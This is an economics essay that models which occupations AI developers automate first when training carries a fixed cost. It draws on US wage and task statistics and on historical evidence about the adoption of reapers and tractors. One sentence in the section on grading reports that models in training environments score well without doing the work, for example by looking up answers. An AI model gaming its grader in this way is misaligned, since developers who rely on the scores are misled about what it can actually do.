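# Which occupations get automated first when AI requires fixed training costs

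## How a fixed cost could decide the order of automation

An employer who needs twice as many sets of accounts kept pays for about twice as many hours of bookkeeping. A developer that trains an AI system to keep accounts pays for the training once and can then copy the system for every customer, so each further set of accounts costs only the computing it uses. *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) makes the same point about tax returns. Filing them is a variable cost, which people and businesses pay millions of times over, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost. Foody heads Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, so he has an interest in the fixed cost looking worth paying, but the distinction between fixed and variable costs is ordinary accounting.

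The fixed training cost is the one-off cost of making an AI system able to do a task or occupation, however often it is later used. The running cost is the cost of each use. When the fixed cost is large and the running cost is small, the size of an occupation starts to matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* puts the number of these jobs in the United States at 1,532,400 in 2025, with median pay of $50,670. That implies a wage bill of roughly $78 billion a year, using the median in place of the average. Suppose, for illustration, that training a system to do the whole job cost $100 million. That is about an eighth of one percent of bookkeepers' total annual pay, but about two years of total pay for an occupation of 1,000 people earning the same amount.

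By this reasoning, developers would automate occupations with large wage bills early and leave those with small wage bills until training AI gets cheaper. If that is right, public wage statistics can be used to predict roughly when workers in each occupation will face economic disempowerment, the loss of income and bargaining power as employers stop needing their labour.

### What a developer pays for once

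Developers build current systems in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes pretraining on 29.2 trillion tokens from web documents, academic literature, books, program code and other sources. Pretraining is a very large one-off cost, but it does little to determine which occupation is automated first, because the same base model is used for bookkeeping, translation and chemistry. It affects the order only to the extent that it leaves the model closer to competence in some kinds of work than in others.

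Adapting the base model to a particular kind of work takes further training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of worked examples, such as receipts paired with correct ledger entries. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely.

The model makes these attempts in a reinforcement learning environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as a set of actions the model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table showing revenue by region from a raw dataset, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single environment like this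 can hold hundreds of tasks, and developers can reuse successful attempts as worked examples for fine-tuning.

Much of the difficulty is in the grading. Models find ways to score well without doing the work, such as looking up the answer, and one founder told Barber and Denain that closing these loopholes takes "many many iterations". Tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy, because a model learns nothing if all its attempts fail or all succeed. MiniMax grades spreadsheet work by recalculating the formulas in the model's workbook with an outside engine and comparing the cell values with those of a correct workbook. Reports and memos can't be checked this way, so the company relies on detailed scoring rubrics instead.

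Examples, environments, graders and training runs are one-off costs, and most are specific to the work being automated. The computing needed to run the system and the time of anyone who checks its output are running costs. Some costs fall between the two. For example, a change in tax law forces the developer to revise its graders and retrain, and every new customer has to connect the system to its own ledgers.

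The order of automation also depends on who pays the training cost. Bookkeepers are numerous but spread across many industries. Professional and technical services employs the most, with only 14% of them, followed by construction with 8%. Hardly any single firm spends enough on bookkeeping wages to justify training its own system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) compares firms that build their own systems with shared deployment, in which one system serves every firm that performs the task, and finds that sharing sharply widens the range of tasks worth automating. An occupation's national wage bill is therefore the right measure of its size only if someone can sell a system to firms across the country.

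The argument also holds only if the work-specific part of the cost is substantial. Li and colleagues observe that an off-the-shelf model is already good enough for some tasks, while many others need further spending on data, computing or a larger model. If training for one task lowered the cost of training for another by enough (an effect called transfer), the fixed cost per occupation would shrink and an occupation's size would no longer predict how early it is automated.

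### Occupations and tasks in US statistics

US agencies classify jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, whose 2018 version has 867 occupations. O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of what workers do, divides some of these further, giving 1,016 titles, and has data on 923 of them. The August 2026 release of its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, or about twenty for each occupation with data. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3 for importance; the rest are "supplemental".

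O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* page lists 28 tasks, including reconciling bank transactions, preparing trial balances, processing payroll, answering telephones and taking cash to the bank. An AI system could do a large share of these tasks, and an employer would still need a person in the office.

O*NET assigns each task to exactly one occupation, although tasks in different occupations overlap a good deal. Its *Tasks to DWAs* file groups these overlapping tasks under shared "detailed work activities", such as reconciling records of sales or other financial transactions. O*NET's *DWA Reference* lists 2,087 of these activities. A developer that has paid to teach a system one activity can presumably sell it wherever that activity occurs, so the wages available to cover the training cost may be those paid for the activity across occupations rather than those of any one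 occupation. Nobody publishes wage totals by activity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports pay and employment by occupation, and Li and colleagues had to estimate how workers divide their time among tasks before they could put a wage value on any of them.

### Three predictions

The most direct prediction is that occupations with larger wage bills will be automated first. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds task-level fixed costs, such as model training and fine-tuning, into a general theory of automation and fits it to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In the model, scale accounts for about 63% of the variation across tasks in AI's comparative advantage over human labour. This strongly supports the prediction, but it comes from a calibrated model. It estimates how much size should matter if the paper's cost estimates are right, and doesn't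 show whether firms behave that way.

The next prediction is that codifiable tasks go first. In the older sense, a task is codifiable if a programmer can state its steps, while in the newer sense a developer training a model needs only a way to check the result. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the technical publisher O'Reilly, says that "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify", whereas older software automates what you can specify. For example, nobody can write down rules for reading a crumpled handwritten receipt, yet anyone can check the total. Calming a client who disputes a bill is hard to codify in either sense.

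In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy adds that, besides having its work checked, the model must be able to start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for the good ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses conditions like these to score nearly every O*NET task, and clerical occupations such as data entry and payroll score highest.

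The remaining prediction is that data-rich tasks are automated first. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) supplies the theory. In its model, producing anything generates data about how to produce it. The data make machines more productive at that task, and once machines can do it more cheaply than people, they take it over and keep generating data. If data help only the task they came from, the outcome depends on σ, how easily the economy substitutes one task's output for another's, and η, how strongly additional data raise machine productivity. If σ ≤ 1/η, machines eventually take over every task. If σ > 1/η, capital can concentrate in the data-rich tasks, which then generate even more data, and people keep some of the work permanently. If data also help other tasks, and a chain of these spillovers connects all the tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever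 the values of σ and η. Data-poor work might therefore be automated late or never, depending on how far training transfers between tasks.

Even where records are plentiful, developers may not be able to get them. Bookkeepers, for example, have a duty to keep their employers' records confidential. But developers can sometimes generate the data they lack. MiniMax produces spreadsheet exercises by having a model carry out operations on an existing workbook and then writing questions to which the resulting workbook is the answer. This works because a computer can check a spreadsheet. Where results are easy to verify, a shortage of human records may hold automation back much less than the data prediction implies.

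### Possible, profitable, carried out

People arguing about AI and jobs often conflate technical feasibility, profitability and job losses, which can come years apart. Automating a task becomes technically possible when some system can do it to an acceptable standard. It becomes profitable when the savings exceed the fixed and running costs combined. The break-even scale is the amount of work at which the savings just cover those costs. Employment falls only after employers have automated the task, and sometimes it doesn't fall at all.

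Cost explains why a firm may not automate work that AI could do. Li and colleagues stress that raising a system's performance from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good in the first place. A firm may sensibly automate the easy portion of the work and keep people for the rest. If the fixed cost alone exceeds the possible savings, the firm automates nothing. Farboodi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In the version of their model with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks only slowly, as a power of time, and people keep the last of these tasks because labour is cheaper, although machines could do them.

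Bookkeeping shows that an occupation can be profitable to automate and still keep most of its jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that software has already automated many bookkeeping clerks' tasks, yet there are still 1.5 million clerks. It projects that their employment will fall by 6%, or 85,600 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. Over the same period it expects about 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupation, so employers could make the whole reduction by replacing slightly fewer of the people who leave.

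Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their scores are not forecasts of net employment. Employment also depends on how many of an occupation's tasks become automatable, whether the saved wages cover what the developer spent on the environment, and how much cheaper output raises demand for the work that people still do. The arrangement of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a workflow when it also carries out the neighbouring steps. Two occupations with the same number of automatable tasks could therefore fare quite differently if those tasks are consecutive in one and separated by work that people still do, such as telephone calls, in the other.

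### Which evidence bears on which prediction

| Prediction | Evidence that can test it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Larger wage bills first | Whether large users adopted earlier machines before small ones; whether developers of other products with high fixed costs favour large markets; cost models of AI; AI use and employment by size of occupation | Large occupations also tend to leave more records |
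| Codifiable tasks first | Task ratings compared with later adoption; the kinds of environment that AI developers buy | A rating alone shows only what is possible |
| Data-rich tasks first | Measures of available records compared with later adoption | Records may be confidential, and developers can generate substitutes |

Each kind of evidence also shows only part of how automation goes from possible to carried out. Exposure scores rate how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, so they measure only what is possible. Cost models estimate whether automation would be profitable. Developers' purchases are informative about what they expect to pay off, but those expectations may be wrong. Usage data record work that people have given to AI, though often as assistance and not replacement. Employment data reflect the final outcome, but also everything else that affects hiring.

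Bookkeepers make a poor test case because all three predictions have them automated early. Their wage bill is large, their sums are checkable and their work consists of making records. Occupations for which the predictions differ are more useful. Power plant operators score high on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's measure, since much of their work is monitoring with verifiable outcomes in settings that a computer can simulate. A forecast based on codifiability would therefore have them automated early, but one based on wage bills would have them automated later, because the occupation is far smaller than bookkeeping. The two forecasts are reversed for schoolteaching, which has an enormous wage bill but results that stay in dispute for decades.

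## A model of who is automated first

Ranking power plant operators and schoolteachers together requires a common scale for the predictors, and the developer's profit provides one. A developer compares what a system would earn with what it would cost to train. The wage bill mostly affects the earnings, while codifiability and data mostly affect the training cost.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an occupation has N workers who each earn w a year, and a developer can train a system to do a share a of their working time. Employers who buy the system save a × w per worker. The developer charges them a share s of that saving, and pays a running cost of c per worker per year. Its annual margin is

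S = N × (s × a × w − c)

Let M be today's value of $1 a year over the life of the system, and F the fixed training cost. Training the system pays if M × S is greater than F. The break-even scale is therefore

N* = F ÷ [M × (s × a × w − c)]

In a hypothetical example, pay is $60,000 a year, the system does 20% of the work, the developer captures 30% of the saving, and the running cost is zero. Each worker then brings the developer $3,600 a year. Over five years at 5% interest, with payment at the start of each year, M is 4.55 and each worker is worth about $16,400 to the developer. The break-even scale is about 3,060 workers if training costs $50 million, and about 61,000 if it costs $1 billion.

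The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives US employment in May 2025 for about 830 occupations. Of the roughly 550 in categories from management through clerical work, only 20 had fewer than 3,060 employees, including astronomers, choreographers and crematory operators. About half (279) had fewer than 61,000, including actuaries, court reporters and translators. This count leaves out farming, construction, repair, production and transport, and the survey omits the self-employed. Under these assumptions, a $50 million training cost would protect almost nobody from automation, while a $1 billion cost would protect about half of the occupations counted but a much smaller share of the workers.

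The example can use headcount in place of the wage bill because it gives everyone the same pay. The $50 million system requires an occupation with a total wage bill of at least about $183 million. Ten of the 20 smallest occupations exceed that amount at their own average pay. There are only 1,190 pediatric surgeons, but they earn $502,050 on average, for a wage bill of nearly $600 million. However, nobody has shown that software could do 20% of a pediatric surgeon's work, and *a* differs between occupations as much as pay does.

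A running cost raises the break-even scale for every occupation. At $1,200 per worker per year, the margin falls by a third and the $50 million system needs about 4,580 workers to break even. At $3,600, the margin is zero and the system can't break even at any scale.

A firm that trains a system for its own staff keeps the whole saving, so s is 1 and the break-even scale drops to about 920 workers for the $50 million system and 18,300 for the $1 billion one. But the firm must employ all of those workers itself, and few employers have 18,300 people doing the same job.

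Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, do similar arithmetic from the employer's side. They convert the training cost into an annual amount T, divide it by the number of deployments n, and add an operating cost and a term that rises with the capability required. The employer replaces a person with the AI system if this total, plus a penalty for the system's risks, is less than the person's cost plus a penalty for human risks. In the example above, a $50 million training cost becomes $11 million a year for five years, or about $3,600 a year for each of 3,060 workers, which is what their employers pay. The two approaches therefore agree at the break-even scale. But the model takes n as given, so it explains when an employer would switch but not which occupations a developer would choose to serve.

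The model usefully adds a risk penalty for unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the employer's reputation. This penalty recurs with every deployment, so selling to more customers lowers the training cost per customer but not the risk of each deployment. People may therefore keep a large occupation where mistakes are expensive, while AI takes over a smaller one where mistakes are harmless.

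### How long smaller occupations wait

If training gets cheaper, occupations that are too small today will become worth automating later. Suppose F falls at a continuous rate g, the interest rate is r, and a system earns S a year indefinitely once it exists. The value today of building it at date t is

e^(−rt) × [S/r − F(t)]

Differentiating with respect to t shows that waiting increases this value as long as S is less than (r + g) × F(t). By waiting a year, the developer gives up the annual savings it would capture (S), but it saves a year's interest on the training cost (rF) and benefits from the fall in that cost (gF). It should therefore build once S reaches (r + g)F.

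This is a much stricter test than profitability. Suppose training costs for the $1 billion system halve every year, so g is about 0.69. At $3,600 per worker, a system that lasts indefinitely is profitable for any occupation with more than about 13,900 workers, but building immediately is the developer's best choice only if the occupation has more than about 206,000. For occupations in between, the developer would profit by building today but would profit more by waiting.

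Solving for the best date gives

t* = (1/g) × ln[(r + g)F₀/S]

where F₀ is today's training cost. If two occupations cost the same to train for, the gap between their dates is ln(S₁/S₂)/g, so neither the training cost nor the interest rate affects it. When costs halve every year, an occupation with a tenth of the savings waits ln(10)/0.69, or about 3.3 years longer.

| How fast the training cost falls | Extra wait if savings are 10 times smaller | Extra wait if savings are 100 times smaller |
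|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Halves every two years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Falls 10% a year | 21.9 years | 43.7 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of size, so even very large differences in size can produce modest delays. In the Bureau's survey, bookkeeping clerks have a wage bill of about $74 billion (slightly less than the figure that includes the self-employed) and tax preparers have one of about $4.7 billion. If training AI for either occupation cost the same and that cost halved every year, tax preparers would be automated about four years after bookkeepers. Desktop publishers, of whom only 3,350 remain, would be automated about eight and a half years after bookkeepers. If costs fell by only 10% a year, the gap between desktop publishers and bookkeepers would be more than half a century.

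It therefore matters which part of the training cost is falling. Computing has been getting cheaper for a long time, but the time of the accountants who write and check practice tasks has not. If expert time makes up most of F, g could be small even while computing costs fall sharply.

Competition brings the dates forward. A developer that waits for the best moment risks losing the market to a rival, and if the first to build keeps the market, someone will build as soon as S exceeds rF. With costs halving every year and 5% interest, that is about 3.9 years earlier. The shift is the same for every occupation, so the gap between large and small ones doesn't change. If rivals can instead enter after the first developer and undercut its price, s falls, and the prospect of this could delay automation for everyone.

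### Thresholds and queues

So far, every occupation gets its system as soon as building one is worthwhile. This assumes that developers can find enough engineers for all such projects. If they can't, the projects form a queue.

Suppose a developer has one team of 200 engineers and two projects. The first would earn a margin of $400 million a year and take the team a full year. The second would earn $100 million a year and take about five weeks, a tenth of a year. Doing the large project first delays the small one by a year, which loses $100 million. Doing the small project first delays the large one by five weeks, which loses $40 million. The developer should therefore start with the small project, even though the large one earns four times as much a year. In general, the developer should take projects in order of annual margin per engineer-year, which is $5 million for the small project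 and $2 million for the large one.

The threshold and the queue often produce a similar order, since both put occupations with large savings relative to cost first. The orders differ when occupations have different kinds of costs. For example, an occupation that requires expensive licensed records but little engineering may be slow to reach the threshold but move to the front of the queue once it does.

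The threshold and queue models also imply different timing. In the threshold model, a sudden 90% fall in training costs would lead to a band of smaller occupations being automated at once. In the queue model, the developer would still have to work through them. At ten occupations a year, 550 would take 55 years, even if every one was profitable from the start. More engineers, or less engineering per occupation, would shorten the queue. AI systems that build training environments could provide both, in which case the queue might clear quickly and leave the threshold as the only constraint.

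### How codifiability and data change the order

The fixed cost of training covers checking the work, obtaining examples of it, and engineering and computing. Codifiable work costs less to check, and good records make examples cheaper to obtain. A smaller occupation is automated before a larger one when its lower training cost more than offsets the smaller savings from automating it.

A modest difference in training costs can change the order at the top of the size ranking. General and operations managers have a US wage bill of about $473 billion, compared with about $250 billion for software developers, so by size alone managers should be automated first. But if AI could take over the same share of each job, software developers would come first as long as management cost more than 1.9 times as much to train for. That is easy to believe because a developer can check a program by running it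 against tests, while a manager's decisions may take years to play out, and their effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens to the firm.

Across the whole range of occupations, differences in size are harder for training costs to offset. Among the occupations counted above, wage bills run from about $18 million for farm labor contractors to $473 billion for the managers, a factor of about 26,000. Since the date of automation depends on ln F − ln S, whichever of the two varies more between occupations predicts the date better. Size will explain most of the order if training costs differ by a factor of ten, but if they differ by a factor of 10,000, codifiability and data could matter just as much.

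In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine "if it can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". They found that US employment had shifted away from such tasks. Their theory effectively assumes that F is affordable for routine tasks and infinite for non-routine ones, because nobody understands the rules of non-routine tasks well enough to program them.

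Autor later named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognize a face or sense that a customer is about to walk out without being able to explain how. Programmers who had to write out every step could not automate tasks that depend on this tacit knowledge. A developer who trains a model may still be able to automate them, but the tacit knowledge raises F.

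Feng and Graetz (2015) made a similar argument in *Rise of the Machines*, pointing out that driving and parts of legal research and medical diagnosis had turned out to be automatable, though all were supposedly non-routine. They assume that machines could in principle do any task, at a cost that rises with the task's complexity, and note that firms can make a task less complex by moving it to a more controlled setting. So F depends partly on how employers arrange the work, and a large employer has more reason to rearrange it.

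Data can strengthen or offset the effect of an occupation's size. More workers usually generate more records, so a large occupation is cheaper to train AI for as well as more lucrative to automate. But a small occupation may be automated first if its finished work is public and the large occupation's records are confidential.

Li and colleagues emphasize that the last gains in accuracy are the most expensive, so the developer has to decide how much of an occupation to automate as well as when. Suppose that automating 20% of the working time costs $50 million and automating 40% costs $500 million. The second 20% costs another $450 million but brings in no more than the first, so with the earlier numbers it is profitable only for occupations with more than about 27,500 workers. In an occupation of 10,000 workers, the developer would automate only the first 20%, and people would do the rest.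 Larger occupations would therefore have a larger share of their work automated, and sooner.

### Transfer makes the cost depend on history

The calculations so far treat the training cost F as a property of the occupation. When training transfers, the cost also depends on what developers have already trained their systems to do. If earlier training covers a share φ of the requirements, the remaining cost is (1 − φ)F.

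When training costs halve every year, a φ of 50% brings an occupation's automation forward by one year, because it cuts the training cost as much as a year's price decline does. Tax preparers, who would otherwise be automated four years after bookkeepers, would need a φ of about 94% to be automated at the same time. Some transfer is likely, because both jobs involve sorting receipts and reconciling figures. But tax preparation also requires knowledge of tax law, so φ might be well below 94%.

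A small occupation similar to a large one can therefore be automated before a medium-sized occupation that has little in common with anything already automated. For instance, if φ is 90%, an occupation will be automated before another with the same F and up to ten times the savings.

Transfer can also justify a project that would not be worthwhile for any single occupation. Suppose that training a system to reconcile records costs $60 million, and that the system would be worth $40 million in bookkeeping and $40 million in hospital billing. Neither market covers the cost, but a developer that sells to both makes $20 million. A model that tests occupations one at a time would wrongly predict that people keep both jobs. Transfer gives developers a reason to start with a project that loses money, if that project makes enough later ones cheaper.

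*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes the most extreme form of transfer, in which nobody in any occupation needs the expertise to do a task once it is automated. For a task that several occupations share, φ is therefore effectively 100%. This is a reasonable simplification for a calculation such as adding up a column of figures. It is less convincing for handling complaints, which may have the same name in a bank and a hospital but require quite different knowledge.

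Transfer also makes the order of automation depend on where developers happen to start. Two developers facing the same wages and training costs could automate the remaining occupations in different orders because they started with different ones. Evidence on how far training carries over between occupations is therefore as important to a forecast as wage statistics.

### When pay matters more than headcount

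If transfer becomes nearly complete and F approaches zero, automation pays for each worker for whom s × a × w exceeds c. With equal running costs and shares of automatable time, better-paid work is therefore automated first.

Economists studied a similar situation before large training costs became a concern. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model, as Feng and Graetz summarize it, firms gradually adopt methods that use less labor and more capital in one task after another. Feng and Graetz add a theory of which tasks those will be. They distinguish a task's engineering complexity from the training a person needs to do it. The two often differ because people are born with abilities, such as seeing and walking, that are very hard to engineer. Bookkeeping is simple for a machine but takes a person years to learn, while waiting tables is the reverse.

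In the model, designing a machine for a task of complexity σ uses up a share of the firm's capital proportional to σ. A worker of skill s must spend a share σ/s of working life on training if the task requires it, and none if the task relies on innate abilities. If two tasks are equally complex but only one requires training, the machine costs the same for both, but labor costs more for the task that requires training, so firms automate that one first. As machines get cheaper, they displace mainly mid-skilled workers. Less skilled workers are partly protected because their wages are low, and highly skilled workers because their tasks are complex and slow to learn.

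Fast food is their example of work that firms could automate but mostly hadn't. A forecast based on the wage bill alone would get it wrong. The United States has 641,070 fast food cooks, who earn an average of $32,390. Their wage bill is about $21 billion, roughly twice that of insurance underwriters. But with the earlier shares, a developer could charge only about $1,940 a year per cook, compared with about $3,210 per bookkeeping clerk. If the system cost $2,500 a year per worker to run, the developer would make money on bookkeeping clerks but lose money on every cook, so more cooks would mean a larger loss. The running cost would probably be higher for cooks, because kitchens also need a physical machine at each site.

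Feng and Graetz find some support for their theory in US data on how long workers take to become proficient. Between 1971 and 2008, the share of employment in occupations with intermediate training requirements fell. The training requirements of those occupations also fell on average, as one would expect if machines had taken over their harder-to-learn tasks. In online retailers' warehouses, for example, software now keeps track of where everything is, and workers follow instructions on a handheld device. Employment and wages grew more slowly in the occupations where training requirements fell most. The published version, *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (2020), also reports empirical support for the model. This is evidence that training requirements matter, but it doesn't show whether an occupation's size matters too, because the basic model has no fixed cost and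 so firms have no reason to consider how many people do a task. Feng and Graetz mention in the 2015 paper that their results still hold with a fixed cost that increases with complexity.

Pay and headcount can also change after the first round of automation, which alters the incentive for the next. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018, when computers took over many routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost mainly their simpler tasks. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost mainly their more expert tasks, which opened the job to more people. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

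If hours per worker stayed about the same, the accounting clerks' real wage bill fell by only about 5%, even though almost a third of the jobs disappeared. The inventory clerks' wage bill more than doubled. After four decades of automation, each occupation was still a large market for developers, but much of the remaining work required expert judgment in accounting and manual work in inventory.

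## Reapers, tractors and telephone exchanges: did large users adopt first?

In 1966 the economic historian Paul David used a break-even scale to explain why American farmers took so long to buy the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833, but farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. David argued that a reaper paid for itself only on a farm with enough grain to cut, and that most farms had too little.

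David's model concerns the buyer of a machine, while the model in the previous section concerns its developer, but the arithmetic is much the same. The farmer pays for the reaper once and then saves wages on every acre. If fixed costs determine who automates first, farmers with a lot of grain should have bought reapers before farmers with little, and large users of later machines should also have led. (Whether inventors chose to work on machines with large markets is a separate matter.)

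### A threshold in acres

Before the reaper, men cut grain with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the stalks. Let C be the price of a reaper, d the share of its price that it loses each year, and r the interest rate. Averaged over the machine's life, the farmer has about half the price tied up in it, so owning it costs (d + r/2) × C a year. If it saves L days of labor per acre and a day's labor costs w, the threshold is

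acres* = (d + r/2) × C ÷ (L × w)

Suppose a reaper costs $130 and lasts ten years, interest is 10%, and the machine saves half a day's labor per acre at $1 a day. It costs $19.50 a year and saves 50 cents an acre, so a farmer needs at least 39 acres of grain to break even. Higher wages or a cheaper reaper would lower the threshold.

*The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (Pomfret 1974) reports David's figures for the main grain-growing counties of Illinois. During the 1850s the threshold fell from 46.5 acres to 35.1, while the average farm's grain rose from 25 acres to 30. The gap shrank by about three quarters, just as farmers began buying reapers in earnest. David attributed less than a third of this change to the growth of farms and the rest to the falling threshold, which he explained by farm wages rising relative to the cost of the machine. So even in the original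 threshold model, farm size explains which farmers bought reapers better than it explains when they bought them.

Comparing the average farm with the threshold doesn't show how many farmers would buy a reaper. The average farm was still below the threshold at the end of the decade, so the number of buyers depends on how many farms were well above average, and David didn't have that information.

### Counting the farms above the threshold

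Ontario farmers adopted reapers about a decade later than farmers in the United States. Pomfret estimated how grain acreage varied among farms there, calculated a threshold acreage for each census year, and assumed that every farm above it had a reaper and no farm below it did. In 1850 the threshold was 43.7 acres and the average farm had 12.9 acres of grain, so the model predicts 270 reapers on some 90,000 farms. It predicts 2,283 reapers in 1860 and 30,080 in 1870, when the threshold was 27.0 acres and the average farm had 20.9 acres of grain.

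The 1871 census counted 36,874 machines, but that total includes mowers, which cut hay, so the prediction may be closer than it looks. The prediction is also sensitive to assumptions about the reaper. Slightly more favorable ones lower the 1870 threshold to about 23.6 acres and raise the prediction above the census figure.

The sudden jump in reaper adoption in the 1860s comes from the distribution of farm sizes. Ontario had a few farms with a great deal of grain and many with a middling amount. While the acreage needed to justify a reaper was high, lowering it by a few acres brought in few new buyers. Once it fell to the size of the middling farms, a similar reduction brought in thousands. A steady fall in the cost of training AI could have the same effect. Little might happen for years, and then many occupations of similar size could become worth automating at about the same time.

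Pomfret also used the model to separate the causes. If only farm sizes had changed between 1850 and 1870, Ontario farmers would have bought 6,401 more reapers. If only wages and machine prices had changed, they would have bought 686 more. The self-rake reaper, which needed one operator instead of two, had a larger effect than either. Without it, the number of reapers would have grown by 13,663 during the 1860s instead of 27,797. In the published version, *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (1976), Pomfret ranks design improvements first, the scale of farming second, and wages and prices third. This reverses David's ranking of size and wages, mainly because Pomfret counts the farms above the threshold instead of using average farm size.

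This is decent evidence that size mattered, but Pomfret compared only the total number of reapers with the total number of farms above the threshold. He didn't check whether the reapers belonged to the farmers with the most grain. If small farmers were buying them too, the model's total could be about right even though its prediction of who adopted first was wrong.

### Farmers who shared

Small farmers in the United States did buy reapers. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, took a random sample from the sales ledgers of the McCormick company, a leading manufacturer. He found that two or more people had jointly bought 24% of the reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859, excluding cases in which the second person only guaranteed the loan. Since each joint purchase involved at least two people, roughly 39% or more of the 1854 buyers were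 sharing a machine.

Other farmers hired a reaper. McCormick claimed in an 1849 advertisement that many buyers had earned back the price in a single year by harvesting for their neighbors. A customer quoted in an 1861 catalog had used his machine on his own farm and about fifteen others. Advertisers had reason to pick flattering examples, but farmers' diaries also record the practice, and by 1858 there was a going rate of 62½ cents an acre for hiring a mower.

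A threshold for each farm matters less if neighbors can share a reaper. By Pomfret's estimate, a reaper could cut about 110 acres in a harvest, so one machine could serve three average Illinois farms with time to spare. Two neighbors with 20 acres of grain each could not justify buying a reaper separately, but they could justify buying one together. A farmer with 10 acres could also justify buying one if enough neighbors would pay to use it.

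Olmstead also disputed David's inputs. A committee of the Illinois State Agricultural Society assumed that a reaper lasted five years. In the example above, replacing a ten-year life with a five-year life raises the threshold from 39 acres to 65. Credit was also expensive: one manufacturer's payment terms in 1860 implied an interest rate of 29%. Olmstead found that correcting just two inputs roughly doubled the threshold, which would put it at about 70 acres even at the end of the 1850s. Few farms grew that much grain, so the boom in sales is hard to explain unless farmers shared reapers.

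His remaining objection is that some farms may have grown a lot of grain because they had a reaper, rather than the reverse. A farmer with a reaper didn't have to find extra hands at harvest time and so could safely plant more.

Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, revisited the question with extensive new data on the early buyers. They found that a surprising number were small farmers, and that local markets and exchanges of reaper services had helped the machine spread quickly. They concluded that the threshold for an individual farm did not usefully explain adoption. This is the most direct evidence on the reaper because it covers who bought the machines as well as how many they bought.

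Pomfret had considered sharing and found no record of it in Ontario. He suggested that it might have been rare there because the harvest lasted only about ten days, and the second farmer to use the machine risked losing overripe grain. An early reaper also weighed more than half a ton, so it was hard to move between farms. To see whether suitable partners lived near one another, he sampled farms in three counties. Medium and large farms had fewer neighbors of their own size than he expected in York County, but more in Huron County. He conceded that his case against cooperation was "far from proven".

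These obstacles limit sharing but don't rule it out. Farmers could share a reaper only with people nearby whose grain could wait a few days. Where they did, adoption depended on the group's total grain, so a district with very little would still have gone without a reaper.

### Tractors and the work they could not do

The same argument arose over tractors a few decades later. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929 a tractor was worth buying on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, but only about half of those farms had one. She blamed a shortage of credit. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that research like this overlooks how little the early tractors could do.

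Tractors of the 1910s and early 1920s could pull a plow or a grain harvester, but they couldn't drive through a field of growing corn without crushing it. A 1922 study found that they could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. Even the 38% overstates how useful the tractor was to corn growers. A corn farm could run on five or six horses, and the jobs the tractor couldn't do required four to six, so a farmer who bought a tractor would still have kept nearly all the horses.

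In 1925 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a general-purpose tractor with adjustable wheels and enough clearance to pass over growing crops. Gross compares counties before and after such machines became common. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership grew faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. These results hold when he controls for farm size, credit and local prices.

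Small grains and corn each occupied about 40% of the land in US field crops in the early 1920s, so the two markets were similar in size. Manufacturers served grain growers first because tractors for small grains were easier to build and worked with plows and harvesters that farmers already owned. Few manufacturers seem to have pursued the corn market urgently. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the general-purpose design, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Ford, the largest tractor maker, had no such project. By Gross's estimate, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more tractors in 1930 if corn regions had adopted them as quickly as wheat regions did.

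The corn farm example is a reason for caution about the share *a* in the break-even condition, the part of a worker's time that an AI system can take over. The earlier formula assumes that an employer who automates 38% of the work saves 38% of the wages. But if the remaining tasks still require the same number of people to be present, the employer may save almost nothing until the system can do nearly everything, and the savings could then come all at once.

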